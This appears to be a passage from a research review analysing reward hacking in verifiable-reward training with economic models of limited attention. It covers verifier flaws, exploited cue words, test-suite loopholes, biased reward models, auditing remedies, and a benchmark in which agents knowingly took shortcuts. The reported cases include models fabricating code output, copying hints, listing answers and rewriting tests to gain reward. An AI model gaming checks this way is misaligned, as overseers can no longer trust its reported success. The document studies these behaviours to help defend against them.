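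High accuracy also does not show that a model learned from rewards for correct answers. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.21%, almost as high as with accurate rewards, then fell as its reasoning became too long to finish. They conclude that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

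Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which purely random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one suspected explanation is that the model's earlier training data included the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noise may partly reflect these models' earlier training.

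Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze experiment could measure this directly, because its test mazes separate the proxy from the intended goal. Researchers could randomly flip a share of the rewards and track how often the policy goes to the empty corner. If information has a constant cost at every decision, the rate of these visits should level off higher when J is lower. If noise only slows learning, policies trained at different values of J should all eventually stop going there.

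## What happens when reward errors follow a cheap feature?

If a verifier wrongly rewards a feature that takes no effort to produce, a rationally inattentive policy stops solving the task once the feature earns more than solving it does, after subtracting information costs. Trained policies sometimes behave this way, but whether they do also depends on how often they produced the feature before training and how many problems it works for, which the economic model leaves out.

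A *systematic reward error* is a wrong reward that depends on some property of the response, such as a phrase or a format, so a policy can learn to trigger it.

Suppose a policy has to choose between two answers that are equally likely to be correct. A correct answer earns r and a wrong one earns nothing. The policy can instead give a response that contains no answer but displays a *cue*, and the verifier accepts that response with probability φ. Displaying the cue requires no information about the problem, so it earns rφ on average at no cost. Working on the problem is worth, after information costs,

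λ ln((1 + e^(r/λ)) / 2)

For r = 1 and λ = 0.5, this quantity equals the coin caller's best net value of 0.717. The policy selects the cue whenever rφ exceeds this quantity. The table gives the switching point for r = 1. These numbers follow from the formula, and no published study appears to have tested them.

| Information cost (λ) | The cue wins when φ exceeds | Accuracy below that point |
|---|---|---|
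| 0.10 | 0.93 | 99.995% |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 98.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 88% |
| 1.00 | 0.62 | 73% |

The policy switches suddenly, going from 98.2% correct to no answers when φ rises from 0.82 to 0.84 at λ = 0.25. It never adopts a cue that works less than half the time, because a blind guess already earns half the reward.

If the policy starts with a good proxy, it can also use the cue as a fallback. In the earlier example of the two fixes, suppose the visible tests are right 95% of the time, the cue works 90% of the time and λ is 0.25. The policy then displays the cue in 84% of the cases where the tests are wrong and in 9% of the cases where they are right. It never submits the other fix, but without the cue it would have done so in 65% of the cases where the tests are wrong. Gui's coding models behaved somewhat like this when they began with honest attempts and looked for the published fix after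 they stalled.

### A cue that can accompany an answer

A policy can add some cues to an ordinary response. With such a cue, a correct answer still earns r, and a wrong one earns rφ on average. The policy therefore always adds the cue, which reduces the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer to r(1 − φ). Random false positives at rate φ would reduce it by the same amount, but here the policy causes the errors by adding the cue.

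Accuracy then declines gradually as the cue works more often. At λ = 0.25, it is 98.2% without the cue, 88% when the cue works half the time, and 69% when it works 80% of the time. When the cue always works, learning about the problem brings no further reward, and the policy is right half the time.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models with cues of both kinds, although they did not use an economic model. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so the researchers could check every answer exactly and then deliberately add flaws to the verifier. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved on a single try.

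| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then reasoned mostly correctly, and accuracy reached a plateau. When it was "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output. This in effect replaced their reasoning, and accuracy collapsed.

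A one-time cost of learning would explain the plateau better than an information cost at every decision. With a cost at every decision, the policy should have stopped doing the arithmetic, because "Certainly" always earned the full reward. Instead, both models stayed far above their starting accuracy. Once nearly every response earns a reward, training has little to reinforce or discourage, and the models seem to have kept the skill they had acquired.

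Egashira and colleagues also tested flaws that worked only some of the time. When "python" earned the reward for a wrong answer 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100.

This resembles the threshold in the cue model, since honest work eventually earned Qwen a reward about 86% of the time, which is between 80% and 100%. It doesn't test the model, though, because nobody measured or varied an information cost. The model also compares the cue with the best honest policy, but Qwen solved only about a fifth of the problems at the start of training. At that point, a cue that worked half the time was the better choice, and Qwen still did not adopt it.

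The verifier's error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed the models. In another version, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues had it accept only those on one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up less accurate. They think the one-sided tolerance pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

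### What the policy already does

In the economic model, every option is available from the start, but a policy in training can only be rewarded for responses it produces. The outcome therefore depends on what it tends to produce at the start. Egashira and colleagues tested this with about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. In each run, the verifier accepted any response that contained one chosen phrase.

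They compared each phrase's initial frequency with its *conditional advantage*, which measures whether responses containing the phrase tend to be more or less correct than the model's other responses to the same problem. The table gives four examples.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
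| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but "Reason step by" was about twice as common at the start. With that phrase, the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had little effect and disappeared during training, although it would have earned the full reward every time. A rationally inattentive learner would have used either phrase in every response, since both take no effort to use and always work.

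Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that damage depends on a cue's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. They suggest that the models ignored "python" when the verifier rewarded it 50% of the time because its conditional advantage was too low. But Egashira and colleagues, who name both factors without multiplying them, calculate conditional advantage from true correctness. Their measure does not change with how often the verifier rewards the cue, so it cannot explain why the models ignored "python" at 50%.

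Several other results suggest that exploration matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in training, so the verifier flaw involving that word had no effect on it. When the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain length range, the models usually triggered the error less than 30% of the time. They did so more often when the range was near 300, about the length that responses reach with a perfect verifier. Length is easy to describe but may be hard for a model to control, so a simple cue is not always easy to produce.

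Gupta and Joshi's review includes an experiment with eight biases planted in a judge, a language model that scores responses. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another experiment they review, policies trained against a judge that accepted or rejected math solutions collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because they learned to submit empty responses. An empty response is about as simple as a cue can be, and the economic model gives every run the same best policy, yet the other five runs did not collapse.

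### One wrong answer shared by many problems

A cue is more useful if it works on many problems. Li and colleagues isolated this effect in their multiplication experiment. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed the same, and they varied only how many of the 64 problems shared that answer. Their transformer was small enough that they could calculate the probability of each of the 100 possible two-digit answers.

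Training sharply reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong when each problem had a different wrong answer, and the model became 97.4% accurate. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, accuracy was only 84.0%. The share of wrong answers in that condition ended between 2% and 56% across ten runs, with a median of 11%, compared with 12.8% before training.

The effect comes from learning on one problem that carries over to others. Training changes the probability of a response in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. If V is the share of responses the verifier accepts, a wrong answer gets a push of 1 − V on a problem that accepts it and −V on one that rejects it. Suppose a share u of problems accept the answer, the model is equally likely to give it everywhere, and every push carries over fully. The average push is

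u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore favors a wrong answer only if the share of problems that accept it exceeds the model's current pass rate. The pass rate started at about 47.5% and rose during training, so the same answer could become more common early on and less common later. This formula is only a rough guide. In the individual cases Li and colleagues checked, a version of it correctly predicted the direction of the effect from other problems 53% of the time, and 70% of the time when it also accounted for where the model already gave the answer.

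When each problem had its own copy of the transformer, nothing could carry over from one problem to another, and it made no difference whether the problems shared a wrong answer. Even when all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the copies reduced that answer's share by 9 percentage points and reached 95.9% accuracy.

The size of the training steps mattered as much as the number of problems. The table shows how much training raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs with the Adam optimizer.

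| Learning rate | Different wrong answer for each problem | Same wrong answer for all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

At each rate, a shared wrong answer led to more cheating than separate ones, but whether cheating rose or fell overall depended on the rate. The increase was clearer with GRPO than with Adam at 0.001. Under GRPO, cheating fell by 10.3 points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66.3 points with a shared one.

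Rational inattention also predicts that, if rewards are equal, the learner should prefer one wrong answer shared by every problem to the correct answers, and the correct answers to 64 different wrong ones. The shared answer carries no information about the problem, the correct answers carry 3.36 nats, and the different wrong answers carry 4.16 nats. The correct answers carry less than the different wrong ones because some products repeat. The results at a learning rate of 0.003 follow the predicted order.

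Another experiment contradicts this explanation. Li and colleagues started every condition from the same trained model, which was about equally likely to give the shared wrong answer on any problem, and varied only the problems on which that answer was rewarded. Training suppressed the answer even when it was rewarded on half the problems. Using it on those problems would still have taken less information than giving the correct answers. The training updates against it on the other problems seem to have mattered more than the information saved, and the economic model has no counterpart to those updates or to a learning rate.

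The researchers then compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all problems and one unique to each. Removing the shared answer eliminated 64 errors, as did removing all the unique ones, so counting errors would not distinguish the repairs. At a learning rate of 0.001, the model was 98.7% accurate after the shared answer was removed and 90.9% accurate after the unique ones were. At 0.003, the gap grew from 8 to 38 points. Learning that carried over between problems explained about 32 of the 38 points but perhaps only 2 of the 8. The verifier's reward was above 97% after either repair, so it would not have revealed the lower accuracy.

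### Does training amplify hacks or inherit them?

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may disagree because of how many problems each hack works on. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, rewriting the test worked on every problem, and training amplified cheating from a few examples. The cheating also carried over to harder programming problems, where one trained model cheated on 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests.

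Flaws in ordinary test suites are usually specific to one task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied them in an experiment whose design and main tests were fixed in advance. Two groups of models trained on the same 250 short Python tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each group consisted of five 400-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

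The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the two groups differed by 0.2 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. The new tasks used the same kind of generated tests as the second group's training, which should if anything have favored that group. This is good evidence that the flaws did little harm on average at this scale, though Zhang could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 1.5 points.

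Zhang could also predict where the false rewards would occur. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the new ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards in training. On tasks that this audit marked as flawed, 46% of rewarded programs failed the new tests, compared with 2% on the rest. A check of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the new tests found that about 48% were wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as faulty new tests or time limits.

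The share of false rewards did not grow during training. The untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes, and on 9 of the 11 tasks Zhang examined, these mistakes were at least as common among their accepted programs as among those of the trained models. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick. Zhang also found no growth in 800-step runs with two other model families, although only one of those tests could have detected a moderate increase.

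These flaws did not follow a feature that was easy to detect. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and finding one that passes a particular test suite may take as much work as writing a correct one, so a rationally inattentive policy would have little incentive to seek them out. Li and colleagues' experiment would lead us to expect training to suppress such isolated errors, but Zhang found that they mostly persisted. Differences in models and tasks could explain the discrepancy, and nobody has measured how much learning carried over between Zhang's tasks.

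Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a general condition for amplification when the verifier accepts every correct response. Let p be the share of responses it accepts, q the share of those that are hacks, and z the log odds of a hack among accepted responses. Under idealized training with very small steps,

dz/dt = p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|²]

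The vectors s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions of parameter change that most quickly raise the log probability of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses, respectively. The dot-product term is positive when changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. The other term is never negative and grows with q.

This helps explain why the initial frequency of hacks matters. When hacks are rare, the pressure toward them is weak, and a negative dot product can outweigh it. As they become more common, they supply more of the training signal, which makes further growth more likely. Hacks that exploit the same verifier flaw can therefore disappear in one model and become dominant in another.

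Moya and colleagues also proved that no one can tell from the training record alone whether hacks are present. If two definitions of correctness agree with all of the verifier's rejections but differ on what it accepts, training produces the same record under both. Zhang's experiment needed a second set of tests to show that the extra 8.4 points of reward did not reflect greater skill.

### Inattentive evaluators

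Verifiers may reward easy-to-see features because the people or models behind them also have limited attention. The model of the two fixes applies to evaluators too. Suppose well-formatted responses are correct 95% of the time, and the evaluator sees the format without effort but needs attention to check correctness. Her errors will then depend on the format, and the probability φ that she accepts a wrong but well-formatted response will depend on her information cost.

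The earlier results for that model imply that she accepts 68% of those responses at λ = 0.30, 92% at λ = 0.33 and all of them at λ = 0.35. A policy with an information cost of 0.25 would switch to a replacement cue once φ passed 0.83. In this derivation, raising the evaluator's cost slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33, is enough to make the policy stop working on the problem.

People inspect selectively, based on features that are easy to observe. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) applied for jobs and apartments under names that signaled different ethnic groups and recorded what employers and landlords looked at. Employers put less effort into reading the resumes of applicants with minority names, while landlords sought more information about these applicants.

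The 2013 version of *Attention Discrimination* reports that landlords in the Czech Republic invited 78% of applicants with majority names to a viewing, but 41% of those with minority names. Employers there invited 13% of applicants with majority names to an interview, compared with 8% for Roma names and 5% for Asian names.

Employers and landlords directed their attention in opposite ways because they differ in selectivity. An employer who rejects most applicants gains little by reading about one who already looks unlikely to succeed, while a landlord who accepts most applicants gains little by checking one who already looks suitable. Bartoš and colleagues call the first kind of market "cherry-picking" and the second "lemon-dropping". A general tendency to ignore minorities would not produce this reversal, so the experiment supports the idea that people direct attention where it could change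 their decision.

By the same logic, a strict evaluator would tend to reject poorly formatted responses without reading them, and so miss some correct ones. A lenient evaluator would accept polished responses without reading them, creating errors that a policy can exploit. Evaluators who usually see good work may become more lenient as a policy improves. No one appears to have tested this in reward training.

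*Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows how raters' habits can end up in a learned reward. Developers often ask people which of two responses is better and fit a score to each response so that the difference in scores gives the log odds of the choice. The paper models those log odds as

η + βΔ

where Δ is the true difference in quality, β is how much attention the rater gives it, and η is a default preference, for example for a familiar format. If β is constant and each response's format adds a fixed bonus b, the fitted score is exactly β times the true quality plus b. The scores match the choices perfectly and still include the bonus.

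The same format bonus does more harm when raters attend less to quality. With b = 0.5 and β = 1, a good format makes up for a quality difference of 0.5. If β falls to 0.25, it makes up for a difference of 2. The model also distinguishes pairs that are equally good from pairs whose difference is hard to see, but raters may split evenly on both. The fitted score then doesn't penalize the hidden flaw.

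Collecting more ratings may not remove these errors, because the errors may not cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency in two sets of human ratings leaned systematically in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. Inattention is only one possible reason for the inconsistency, since raters may also have no settled opinion or read the question differently.

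### Reward models that favor style

A *reward model* is a network trained on such comparisons to score new responses. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five stylistic biases, using simple counts that include the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A policy can change all of these counts without any information about the question.

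Length is the best-studied example. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant length biases in every reward model it tested. An older model did no better than chance at choosing correct answers over wrong ones when the answers had their original lengths, but it strongly preferred the correct answers when they were long. Newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes favored short wrong answers over correct ones.

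A preference for length is sometimes reasonable. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses can contain more useful information, and cites evidence that scores rise with length when the added text is informative. Without any correction, the relationship flattens after roughly 100 tokens. The paper also cites a clearer error, in which reward models scored responses higher when they stated more confidence but were otherwise identical.

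To separate style from quality, *BiasReducer* (2026) collected pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These pairs test whether a reward model follows style when style conflicts with human judgment, but they cannot reveal errors that people and the model share, because the human choice serves as the correct answer.

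These biases have at least two possible sources. Raters may have favored style because checking substance took effort, or the reward model may have learned style first because it was easier to extract, as image classifiers did with backgrounds. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the trained reward model's biases alone.

A fixed reward model also cannot adapt when a policy starts to exploit it. Suppose 95% of well-formatted responses were originally correct, but only 60% are correct once the policy exploits formatting. A rationally inattentive evaluator with λ = 0.35 who noticed the change would start checking again, and would accept only about 8% of wrong, well-formatted responses instead of all of them. A reward model trained to reproduce her original judgments would keep accepting them all until someone retrained it.

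## What do the models imply for designing rewards?

The formula for complete reliance on a proxy gives a designer four quantities to change. When a verifier's errors are random, the learner ignores the intended feature whenever

ln(p/(1 − p)) ≥ rJ/λ

A designer can lower p by adding training cases in which the proxy fails, raise J with a more accurate verifier, lower λ by making the intended feature easier to extract, or raise r by increasing the reward for a correct response. The table starts from a learner that relies completely on the proxy, with p = 95%, J = 0.8, λ = 0.3 and r = 1, and changes one quantity at a time. The results are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

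| Change | Share of the proxy's errors caught |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The proxy fails in 10% of training cases instead of 5% | 38% |
| The verifier makes no errors (J = 1) | 32% |
| The information cost falls by half | 91% |
| The reward for a correct response doubles | 91% |

Verifier accuracy has the least room for improvement, because J cannot exceed 1. Adding cases in which the proxy fails has a logarithmic effect, so each doubling of their share lowers the left side by about 0.7, whether the share starts at 1% or 0.01%. Common training methods cancel any increase in the size of the reward, which otherwise looks like the easiest change because it needs no new data or tests.

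### Why a larger reward may change nothing

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Making every reward ten times as large multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by ten, so each response's score stays the same. Larger rewards also gain no weight against the penalty for leaving the reference policy, because that penalty is outside the normalized score in the standard objective, which *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives in full. To give rewards more weight against the penalty, the designer would have to lower the penalty's coefficient.

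Normalization, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, in effect sets the stakes. *Plan-R1* (2025) points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, so the division multiplies them by at least two. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), training on normalized pass-or-fail rewards maximizes 2 arcsin √s instead of the success rate s. The slope of that function, 1/√(s(1 − s)), is 2 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time.

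Multiplying the reward does matter when another term is added to it before normalization without being multiplied too. Suppose a group contains two correct responses and two wrong ones, and one of the correct responses loses 0.2 for its length. With a reward of 1 for correctness, the normalized scores of the two correct responses differ by 0.44. With a reward of 10, they differ by only 0.04, so the longer response is barely at a disadvantage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar case, in which agents earned a small bonus for intermediate steps. In groups where every attempt failed, the size of the bonus canceled out unless a penalty for invalid actions was included in the same normalization.

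A designer could use this by moving the penalty for leaving the reference policy into the reward, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* predicts that doing so distorts the objective, and training collapsed in the paper's experiments.

The two-fix model implied that the reward matters most in the cases where the proxy fails. GRPO also cancels the effect of scaling up rewards for those cases, because it normalizes rewards within each problem's group of responses. Doubling all the rewards for one problem therefore leaves its normalized scores unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses per group, normalization preserves only which response earned more. A designer who wants to emphasize certain problems has to weight them after normalization or include them more often.

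Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derived one such weighting. They studied training that maximizes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The best policy is the same as in ordinary training with each problem's reward multiplied by

k(1 − s)^(k−1)

where s is the best policy's own success rate on that problem. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem it solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. Since the best policy depends only on the ratio of reward to penalty, lowering the penalty on hard problems works equally well.

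The multiplier should help a policy that fails wherever its proxy fails, as long as the verifier is accurate there. If the verifier also accepts a hack, the multiplier raises the reward for the hack as much as for an honest solution, on the problems where an honest solution is least likely to succeed. Matrenok and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and programming but did not measure reliance on proxies.

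### Changing what the verifier accepts

Adding more cases where the proxy fails will help only if the verifier rewards the right behavior in them. In the maze experiments described earlier, the mouse was always rewarded for finding the cheese, so each maze with the cheese away from the corner discouraged going to the corner. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, the verifier accepted a list of the eastbound trains every time, so more puzzles of the same kind would only have given the policy more practice at writing lists.

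To detect the lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars without changing their properties. A rule such as "trains with a red car go east" still sorts the renamed trains correctly, but a list of the old names fails. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the one with new names. Some shortcuts were plain lists, and others had the form of a rule but named particular cars instead of a property such as color.

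A few models took most of the shortcuts. GPT-5-nano took 368 in 1,000 puzzles and accounted for almost three quarters of all shortcuts in the ten hardest levels. GPT-5 took four. Models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without verifiable rewards took none, although for OpenAI's models this classification is a presumption. In a cleaner comparison between two versions of the open model OLMo with 32 billion parameters, the original took no shortcuts and a version with longer reinforcement learning took 13.

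The results for GPT-5-mini help explain why shortcuts rose with reasoning effort. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, the model solved 8% at low effort and took no shortcuts. At high effort, it solved 44% and took shortcuts on another 24%. Extra reasoning therefore turned failures into both honest solutions and shortcuts. Thinking of using a list apparently took some search, even though a list is easy to write.

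Mutual information is a poor measure of effort here because copying the labels of 20 trains can carry up to 13.9 nats, while picking the right rule from 1,000 equally likely ones carries only 6.9. A model that penalizes the two separately could put almost no penalty on copying. Under almost any penalty for finding the rule, the learner would then do better by submitting a copied list that always passes, so the verifier has to be fixed.

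Helff and colleagues tested that remedy by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with identical settings, except that one earned rewards from the original check and the other from the renamed one. Under the original check, reward and performance on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while performance leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. Under the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

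This is strong evidence that the verifier caused the shortcuts in this setting, although there was only one run of each kind. The gap appeared late, which fits a policy that had to discover the list before training could reinforce its use. A policy that could choose any response from the start would have used the list immediately.

Renaming the trains is an unusually good repair because a valid rule never depends on a train's name, so no valid rule is rejected. Many tasks have no such property to exploit.

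### Stricter tests can reject correct work

Most stricter verifiers accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.8. A stricter suite that accepts only 5% of wrong programs but rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.75. If the errors are random, the stricter suite gives the policy less incentive to use information beyond its proxy.

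Gupta and Joshi's review suggests that this is a practical problem. In one audit of coding environments, 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written to close loopholes were defective and rejected the reference solution. Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model judge can also make the reward less accurate. On one set of math problems, the rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. The earlier learner with λ = 0.25 needed a J of at least 0.74 to look beyond a 95% proxy, so it would look beyond the proxy with the rule but not with the judge.

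J is the wrong measure to use when a policy can learn to trigger the errors. A designer might then reasonably tolerate more false rejections to remove one false acceptance that works on every problem. In the multiplication experiment described earlier, removing the wrong answer that all 64 problems shared raised accuracy more than removing 64 separate wrong answers.

Even an accurate verifier may have to be used much of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, switching to an exact verifier every 10 steps meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse required the exact verifier every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the rewarded word. In another study they review, researchers retrained judges to reject phrases that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances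 had caused, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Some repairs take little effort. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's audit removes about half of the false acceptances.

### Auditing some of the accepted responses

A designer can also keep the verifier unchanged and check a sample of the responses it accepts. Moya and colleagues showed that the training record cannot reveal hacks. They also proved that no method using only that record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct responses. This limit applies to regularization because it uses only the policy and the verifier's rewards.

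Moya and colleagues' remedy adjusts the training update so that audited hacks become less likely. The same adjustment could also make correct responses less likely if they resemble the hacks. In a small simulation, an unrefined version of the method made both less likely at first. They therefore remove the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct response, any probability the hacks lose then goes to correct responses.

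They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint. The table gives results on new prompts.

| Training | Correct responses |
|---|---|
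| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of every accepted response | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses. Partial auditing worked almost as well as full auditing, although the proof assumes the audits cover every hack. The task was favorable to auditing, since there was one obvious hack and the audits made no mistakes.

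The cue model roughly indicates how much auditing might be needed if an audit only takes back the reward for a hack. With stakes of 1 and λ = 0.25, honest work is worth 0.83 after information costs. A hack that always passes is worth 1 minus the audit rate, so auditing more than 17% of accepted responses makes honest work the better choice. At λ = 1, the necessary rate is 38%. These rates are derived from the model and assume that the policy can already do the honest work.

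### Making the honest route easier

The evidence for lowering λ comes partly from image classification, where Hermann and colleagues made classifiers rely less on backgrounds by enlarging the birds in the images. More training data and suitable pretraining can have a similar effect, because more data spreads the work of learning a feature over more examples and pretraining does that work beforehand.

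The closest evidence for language model agents comes from *BAITBENCH*, a benchmark by Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026). They asked seven agents to build models that predict a target from 50 numerical features and to improve a public test score. The agents did not know that a second, hidden test would show whether the improvement was real. One data set contained repeated measurements from the same sources, such as devices, and each source had its own fixed offset. An agent could look up a source's average instead of learning from the features, but this would not help on the hidden test, which used new sources. Another data set had near-copies of the test examples in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent would report that there was nothing to learn.

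Across all runs, the judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to fit. With 100 rows, an agent has only 80 training examples for 50 features.

The decline fits the prediction for a lower λ, but the coin-flip task may account for some of it, because overfitting is easy with 20 public labels and almost impossible with 20,000. The rate also did not fall in the task with repeated sources, where looking up the average was still easy and scored better than any honest method could. Making honest work easier seems to help less when the proxy yields a higher score.

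Prasad and colleagues also warned agents against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts in the prompt for half of the runs, but this lowered the hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked somewhat more often with the warning. Requiring agents to judge the validity of each experiment made almost no difference. They hacked in 40 of 71 runs with the requirement and 35 of 63 without it.

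When the agents hacked, they usually knew they were taking a shortcut. Six of the seven showed that they had recognized it in most of the runs that both judges classified as hacking. A warning does not change the score, the data or the difficulty of the task, so under the economic model it has no effect unless the agent also values following the instruction. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may respond to such instructions more reliably.

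### When part of the goal goes unmeasured

Higher stakes can backfire if the reward leaves out part of what the designer wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) made this argument about pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

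In a simplified version of their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and what matters to the worker is the total. If the pay per unit of measured effort is α, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour of either task is equally tiring, but only the measured task earns anything, so any positive α moves all effort to it. If the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed wage can be the best contract, provided the worker will do some of each without extra pay. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure.

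Rational inattention models lead to the opposite advice about stakes because they describe a different situation. In the two-fix model, the learner is rewarded for correct fixes and follows the proxy only to save effort, so raising the reward makes a careful check worthwhile. When the learner is instead rewarded for passing tests and correctness goes unmeasured, raising the reward strengthens the incentive to pass tests in any way that works. A designer needs to know which situation applies before raising r.

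A constant reward gives a policy no training signal, so the nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to train less on the measured task and keep more of what the model learned before. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies carry over more directly. One is to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. Another is to restrict competing activities instead of offering larger rewards for the desired task. For example, a developer could prevent the model from editing the test file in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which removing such opportunities for exploits cut the exploit rate of tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

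### Is reward hacking an equilibrium?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI and conclude that no training method can avoid reward hacking. They present five axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny, but their conclusion also depends on an assumption about how the agent weighs each quality.

The first axiom is that quality has several dimensions, such as accuracy, brevity and tone. This is hard to dispute for most tasks, although the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides quality.

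The second is that an evaluation reports fewer dimensions than quality has. Wang and Huang then assume that the agent gives each dimension i a weight of

g rᵢ + (1 − g) wᵢ if the evaluation measures it

(1 − g) wᵢ if it does not

Here wᵢ is the value the designer places on the dimension, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and g is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's goal, drives the agent. Unmeasured dimensions get relatively less weight, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

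Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, quality grows with the square root of effort, g is one half, and the evaluation measures only the first dimension. If r₁ equals w₁, the agent puts 20% of its effort into the unmeasured dimension instead of the ideal 50%, and total quality is 5% below the ideal. If r₁ is four times as large, the unmeasured share drops to 4% and total quality is 17% below the ideal.

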